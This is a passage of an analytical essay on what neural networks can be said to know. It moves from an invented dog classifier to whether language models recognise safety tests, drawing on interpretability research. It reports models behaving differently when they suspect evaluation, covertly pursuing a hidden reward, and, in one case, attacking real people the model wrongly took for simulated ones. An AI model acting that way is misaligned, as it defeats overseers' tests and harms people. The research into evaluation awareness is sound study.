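Davies thought networks would fail his conditions because they represent a word slightly differently in each context, as with "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations need only be close enough for the network to process them in the same way. The main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to reworded prompts and mostly left other facts unchanged. But Hase and colleagues later found that editing other places in the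 model worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

In the experiments on implanted facts, direct edits made by a newer method still did not spread to indirect consequences. This suggests that a structure that handles every rewording of a sentence may still fall well short of a belief. The test also does not require truth, since the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome passes it. Budding deliberately leaves open whether tacit knowledge deserves to be called knowledge in a stronger sense.

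In the dog classifier, the mammal state is the common structure behind the answers for Labradors, poodles and beagles, but also for cats. The pattern it matches is therefore "mammal", and this account doesn't support "dog" unless the engineer finds another structure that handles only dogs.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, define another kind of knowledge, which they call instrumental, by a set of abilities, and distinguish it from the "worldly" knowledge that people have. We can therefore attribute instrumental knowledge to a system without first showing that it contains a model of the world. The classifier can reliably pick out the dogs in the developers' collection, so it has instrumental knowledge of which photographs show dogs relative to that task, but not relative to the task of sorting the shelter's dogs from its cats.

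Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, object that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. For example, a weather model can be very successful without anyone supposing that it knows it will rain. Calling the classifier's ability "instrumental knowledge" is harmless as long as nobody takes it to include belief, but it adds little to saying that the classifier does the task well.

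### Safety at the shelter

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses this condition to ask when people can know that a classifier's answers are right. Suppose a system detects Covid well but also answers "Covid" for patients with SARS. Where SARS is very rare, its answers can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS. Vandenburgh suggests that an error could easily have happened if it is probable enough, given the system's answer.

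The dog classifier has the same fault. Suppose that the shelter runs it on 10,000 photographs, of which 6,000 show dogs, 3,800 cats and 200 birds. Suppose also that the classifier answers "dog" at the rates the engineer measured for the mammal state, which were 96% for dogs, 91% for other mammals and 7% for other animals. It will then answer "dog" for about 5,760 dogs, 3,458 cats and 14 birds, or 9,232 photographs in all. The chances that each proposition is false, given that answer, are

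$$P(\text{not a dog}\mid \text{answer})=\frac{3472}{9232}\approx 0.376,\qquad P(\text{not a mammal}\mid \text{answer})=\frac{14}{9232}\approx 0.0015.$$

An error counts here as a nearby possibility if its chance is above 1%. When the photograph shows a Labrador, the answer "dog" is right but unsafe, because a photograph of a cat could easily have produced the same answer. A staff member who concludes that the animal is a dog does not know it. A staff member who knows about the fault and concludes only that the animal is a mammal has a safe belief based on the same answer. Vandenburgh discusses what users know, but the same calculation would apply to the network's own beliefs, if it has any.

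At a kennel with 9,900 photographs of dogs and 100 of cats, the classifier would answer "dog" for 9,504 dogs and 91 cats. The chance that a "dog" answer is wrong is just under 1%, so "dog" is safe too. If ten more photographs showed cats instead of dogs, the chance would rise above 1%, and thousands of correct answers would stop being knowledge. Any exact threshold has this odd result. It may be better to say that the answers become gradually less safe as the number of cats rises.

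The calculation covers the different animals that could have been in front of the camera, so it assesses how the classifier arrives at its answer. If the animal were held fixed, "this is a dog" might seem bound to be safe when said of a Labrador, because that animal could not easily have been a cat.

A network can even rely on an irrelevant feature and still be safe. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1 as well. It calculates

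$$z=x+0.3\,xy$$

and reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5. When *x* is 1, *y* changes *z* from 1 to 1.3, but the answer is right either way. An engineer who finds that fur affects the dog classifier's calculations would still have to show that fur can make its answers wrong.

For a Labrador at the shelter, the accounts disagree as follows.

| Account | Knows "mammal"? | Knows "dog"? |
|---|---|---|
| True belief with all its consequences | no | no |
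| Justification from training labels | no | yes |
| Intellectual virtue | perhaps | no |
| Tacit knowledge | yes | no |
| Instrumental knowledge | not tested by the developers' task | yes for the developers' task, no for the shelter's |
| Safety | yes | no |

Accounts based on the labels or on success at the original task best support "dog", while those based on how the network works or what it would do with other animals best support "mammal". People may therefore disagree about what the classifier knows even if they agree on every fact the engineer has found.

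### From the stronger proposition to the weaker

Because "dog" entails "mammal", a belief in "mammal" must be at least as safe as a belief in "dog" based on the same answer. But the entailment doesn't guarantee that someone who believes "dog" also believes "mammal". A child may recognize dogs perfectly without having heard of mammals.

The same can happen inside a network. A better classifier might have a state that means "dog" and leads only to the answer "dog". Its developers might then add a second output for animals that feed their young on milk, and train that output only on photographs of horses and lizards. The "dog" state will help with the new task only if something connects it to what dogs have in common with horses. Otherwise the network has the stronger proposition but can't use the weaker one. An engineer could test for this connection by activating the "dog" state artificially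 and seeing whether the second output changes.

Slocum and colleagues found failures of this general kind when direct edits to a language model implanted one consequence of a claim without the others. The true-belief definition rules out such failures, because a model that doesn't believe the consequences doesn't count as believing the original claim. This definition also makes it harder to describe a network that has learned to recognize dogs and nothing else about them.

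A network might also have both beliefs but form them in different ways. Suppose its "dog" state is very reliable, while a separate "mammal" state is active for mammals and for many stuffed toys. If the network were shown a Labrador, it could know "this is a dog", but its belief "this is a mammal" would be unsafe because it didn't come from the first belief.

### Knowledge that never reaches the output

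A model may also contain information that it doesn't express. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, the measure is

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}.$$

Two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so a method that ranks the correct answer higher in five of them scores 5/6. An external method may use only the probabilities the model gives to words in its output, while an internal method may also use the model's intermediate calculations. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks the answers better than any external one.

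In three language models, the internal method scored higher than every external method tested, by a relative average of 40%. At that gap, an external score of 0.50 would correspond to an internal score of 0.70. For 9% of the questions, the internal method ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that a model can contain more information than its answers show. Whether that information amounts to knowledge depends on the account of knowledge. It does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of accuracy, but it fails their standard of use if it plays no part in what the model writes. Anyone who judges only by outputs would say the model doesn't know the right answers. On a causal account of basing, the hidden information is not the basis of the wrong answers the model gives instead.

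A correct ranking also doesn't show how strong the known proposition is. Suppose the right answer for a photograph is "dog" and the wrong candidates are "lizard", "parrot" and "kettle". A network that detects only mammals can get a perfect score, but it couldn't reliably rank "dog" above "cat" if "cat" were added. A language model could likewise rank "Berlin" above "Paris" and "Madrid" as the capital of Germany if it had only the information that the capital is a German city. To test for the stronger proposition that the capital is Berlin, researchers have to include other German cities, such as "Hamburg", among the candidates.

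## A worked case: does a language model know it is being tested?

The dog classifier is a small, invented example, but developers make the same kind of claim about their most advanced language models when they say that a model knows, or at least suspects, that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two new versions of Anthropic's Claude produced text expressing this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the new models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, since a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it.

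### The candidates

The strongest candidate is "my developer is testing my safety". It entails "this is a test", which entails "this is a test or some other artificial situation". "Someone is testing my safety" and "my developer is testing me" fall between the first two in strength, and neither entails the other.

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models. "This text resembles published benchmarks" is an independent proxy for "this is a test", meaning that either can be true without the other. Developers write new tests that resemble no benchmark, and people paste benchmark questions into ordinary conversations.

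| Situation | "my developer is testing my safety" | "this is a test" | "test or other artificial situation" | "resembles published benchmarks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs a newly written safety test | true | true | true | false |
| An outside body runs a newly written safety test | false | true | true | false |
| The developer runs a published coding benchmark | false | true | true | true |
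| A user sets up a role-play | false | false | true | false |
| A student asks for help with a benchmark question | false | false | false | true |

The engineer next has to choose a view of what determines content. The developers' labels could support "dog" as the meaning of the classifier's answer, but a language model's internal states have no such labels, so it is more natural to let their content depend on how the model uses them. The engineer then has to find out whether the model treats tests differently from role-plays, and safety tests differently from coding tests.

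### Turning activations into text

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used ordinary English as the compressed version in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

The researchers start with three copies of a language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged. It processes some text, and they record its activation at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation.

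If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text, and trained both copies on the resulting summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The verbalizer received a higher reward when the rebuilt activation was closer to the original,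 while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style helped keep the verbalizer's text readable. The finished pairs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Other tools, called "activation oracles", answer questions about activations. Researchers train them on activations for which they already know the right answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built several and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10%. A question such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" also suggests an answer, a hint the verbalizer doesn't get.

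But the verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer things the target had not. If an activation encoded only that a text was a bug report in a certain format, the verbalizer could recognize the format and write "benchmark". Powerful probes have the same problem.

### False details and general themes

The descriptions often contain false details. For example, the verbalizer's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage did not refer to. The researchers used another model to pick out claims they could check against the original text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that the verbalizer repeated at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly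 the same throughout training.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. Deleting a false claim on the right subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. This makes sense because the reconstructor can infer from the name of a Korean chronicle that the text is about Korean history, even if the text never mentions that chronicle. As with Warfield's miscount, the false claim is useful because it implies a more general claim that is true.

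Good reconstruction is therefore much better evidence for the theme of a description than for its exact wording. Suppose the theme accounts for 70% of the variance in the activations, and one independent detail, whether an artificial scene is a test or a role-play, accounts for another 5%. A verbalizer that always got both right would allow an FVE of 0.75. One that got the theme right but guessed the detail would still allow 0.70, because the reconstructor would learn to ignore the guess. Both scores are within the range the researchers achieved.

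Paraphrasing the descriptions, or translating them into French, lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on their meaning rather than on a code hidden in the wording. Since "test" and "artificial scene" differ in meaning, an engineer could swap one for the other in a description and see which gives the better reconstruction, on both tests and role-plays. If "test" gave better reconstructions on tests and worse ones on role-plays, the activations would probably encode the difference in meaning.

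Sparse autoencoders, an older tool, break activations down into a fixed set of features. These features mostly agreed with the descriptions, but the descriptions were often more specific, so the agreement again mainly supports the weaker reading.

All these checks compare claims about the text the model was reading with the text itself. "The model suspects a test" is a claim about the model, so it can't be checked this way.

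### Unspoken awareness

To look for awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. Another model judged whether each description showed awareness of being evaluated. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with that model 97% of the time. A response counted as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did.

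Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never mentioned being tested. It was under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. The paper reports a rate above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it was being tested.

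These are not levels of confidence, and the researchers warn against reading them that way. If each token independently had a chance *q* of producing an aware description, the rate for whole responses would be

$$1-(1-q)^{50}.$$

A rate of 26% would then require a *q* of only about 0.6%, and a rate of 1% a *q* of about 0.02%. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the calculation shows how much the rates depend on the number of tokens sampled. The method can also miss awareness. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model's output stated a suspicion of being tested more often than the descriptions indicated one, and descriptions taken right beside such statements showed no sign of that suspicion.

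Conversations on claude.ai are also an imperfect comparison for coding problems. Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, Claude Code, is a closer one, and the method flagged 2 of 50 of those sessions (4%). It flagged awareness 6.5 times as often on the benchmark as in these sessions, compared with more than 26 times as often as on claude.ai. Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, so a state that represents "this text is about testing" could have produced the same result.

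The wording of the descriptions matters more for choosing between the candidates. The researchers counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness on SWE-bench, and "a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Both fit "this text resembles published benchmarks" at least as well as "this is a test". In the blackmail test, one description included "this is a safety evaluation context", which fits a stronger candidate, and another included "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", which fits the weakest. A single rate for "evaluation awareness" combines all of these descriptions.

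The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a friendly message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measured rate was the same or lower on all 11, though several of the differences could be due to chance. This shows that the state depends on how a prompt looks. But the rewritten questions are still part of a test, so a weaker response makes the model more likely to miss a test if the state means "this is a test", and is correct if the state means "this resembles a benchmark". To find out which it means, researchers would need benchmark questions that people are plainly using for something other than testing, and tests that are openly described as tests but don't resemble a benchmark.

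The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, found that models could not reliably tell records of real use from the same kind of task run in its testing software. When asked, however, they could reliably tell alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, from harmless real use. So the models distinguished the tests by their tasks rather than by the software. But alignment evaluations often involve wrongdoing and harmless conversations do not, so the models might have been detecting wrongdoing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some evidence against that explanation for their own method, because its rate stayed low on real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round its safeguards.

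### Changing the states

Steering can show whether the descriptions respond to a state inside the model. The researchers found a direction by comparing a prompt saying that the model was being tested with a similar prompt that did not. Steering Opus 4.6 in this direction raised the measured rate on all six evaluations, and steering it in the opposite direction lowered the rate. This is good evidence that the method measures something connected with testing. It can't show which proposition the state represents, because the first prompt made all three nested candidates more likely.

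Another experiment changed the model's behaviour by editing the descriptions. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the verbalizer's description and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit did not name any number, so it probably changed something the model used to choose its answer. However, the original behaviour did not appear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Anthropic's public service.

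The most direct evidence that test-like content affects safety behaviour comes from Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, *Claude Sonnet 4.5*. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and became active when the model read emails meant to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

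This shows that the features affect behaviour, but their labels don't match the claim that the model knows it is being tested. "This is a test" doesn't imply "this is fake or suspicious", because a test can consist entirely of genuine material, and the reverse doesn't hold either, because a fraudulent email to a real user is fake and suspicious. Suppressing the feature might make a model less wary of deception in general, which could change its behaviour without changing any view about testing. Running the same experiment on fraudulent emails in real use would help to separate these explanations. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes the system card's statement that the model recognized many of the evaluations as "tests of some kind", which is a weaker claim than that it recognized safety tests by Anthropic.

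A model's internal awareness of a test need not affect its behaviour much. Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, says that internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a measure meant to include whether the model uses its awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how clearly the model's awareness of a test shaped a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, but objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This objection is good because a judge's finding that a state shaped a choice is weaker evidence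 than changing the state and seeing a different choice.

### Suspicions in the models' own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning often mentions testing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) gives results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

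A model can consider whether it is being tested and decide that it is not. The 96% figure also comes only from tests. If the model raised the question as often in real conversations, raising it would be no evidence that the model could recognize a test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compares tests with real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real coding work. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Depending on which rates belong to which model, a model was between about 2.4 and 18 times as likely to mention being evaluated in a test as in real work.

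The models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Both groups of runs shared the proposition "this is a test", so it alone cannot explain the difference. The stronger proposition "this is a test of whether I respect warnings" predicts the behaviour better. The comparison does not prove that the inference caused the success, because runs in which the purpose was easier to see may also have been easier in other ways. The study also matched tests to real cases only approximately.

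### Choosing a verb

"Represents" is the least demanding of the four verbs. It requires the model to have and use a state that carries the proposition. "Suspects" adds an attitude, in which the model treats the proposition as a serious possibility. "Believes" requires the model to have settled on the proposition and to meet the four standards for belief reasonably well. "Knows" adds truth and safety. Anyone who denies that language models have beliefs will probably also reject "suspects", since a suspicion, like a belief, is an attitude towards a proposition.

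| Proposition | Main evidence | Missing discriminating input | Verb warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My developer is testing my safety" | Some descriptions mention a safety evaluation, but not who is running it | The same safety test, run once by the developer and once by an outside body | None for the whole proposition; "suspects" for a safety test, in some runs |
| "This is a test" | Models say so much more often in tests than in real use | Role-plays and other invented scenes that are not tests | "Suspects", in many runs |
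| "This is a test or some other artificial situation" | Descriptions of constructed scenarios; features for fake content that affect behaviour | Real events that look contrived | "Represents", provisionally; "believes", in runs where the model says so and acts on it |
| "This text resembles published benchmarks" | Descriptions of benchmark formats; lower rates after realistic rewriting | Benchmark questions in plainly real use | "Represents", provisionally |

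If the engineer has to choose one of the three nested propositions as the content of the internal states, the rule of ascribing the strongest one that survives testing does not yet support choosing "this is a test", because nobody has reported running the test on role-plays. The models' written reasoning supports the stronger claim more directly, since it often mentions evaluation explicitly. Coherence, one of the standards for belief, would be fairly easy to check. An engineer could ask a model in the same conversation how likely each of the three propositions is, and see whether it ever rates a stronger one as more likely than a weaker one.

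"Knows" is harder to justify, because it depends on how often the same signs occur in real use. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 conversations are tests, and the model forms the belief "this is a test" in 26% of the tests and 1% of the real conversations. It will form the belief 125 times and be wrong in 99 of them, or about 79%. Even when the belief is true, it is unsafe. If 9,900 of the conversations were tests, the belief would be wrong only about 0.04% of the time. The same model could therefore know that it was being tested during a long series of pre-release evaluations, and fail to know it in an identical test after release. This calculation treats Anthropic's measured rates as rates of belief, which they may not be.

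A model may know, even after release, that it is being tested if the test contains clear enough signs, but in other tests it cannot know. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that parts of that model's evaluation lacked context and could easily have matched a situation in real use, so the model could not have known that they were tests. Its behaviour had improved in those parts too, which suggests that recognizing tests was not the main reason for the improvement.

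A model can also be right that it is in a test and then draw a false conclusion. In four cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. In a separate UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that these people were simulated, which does not follow from being in a test.

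It is doubtful that Mythos 5 even believed the further claim that the people were simulated. It also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. If those answers expressed its beliefs, it did not make those attacks because it believed the people were simulated.
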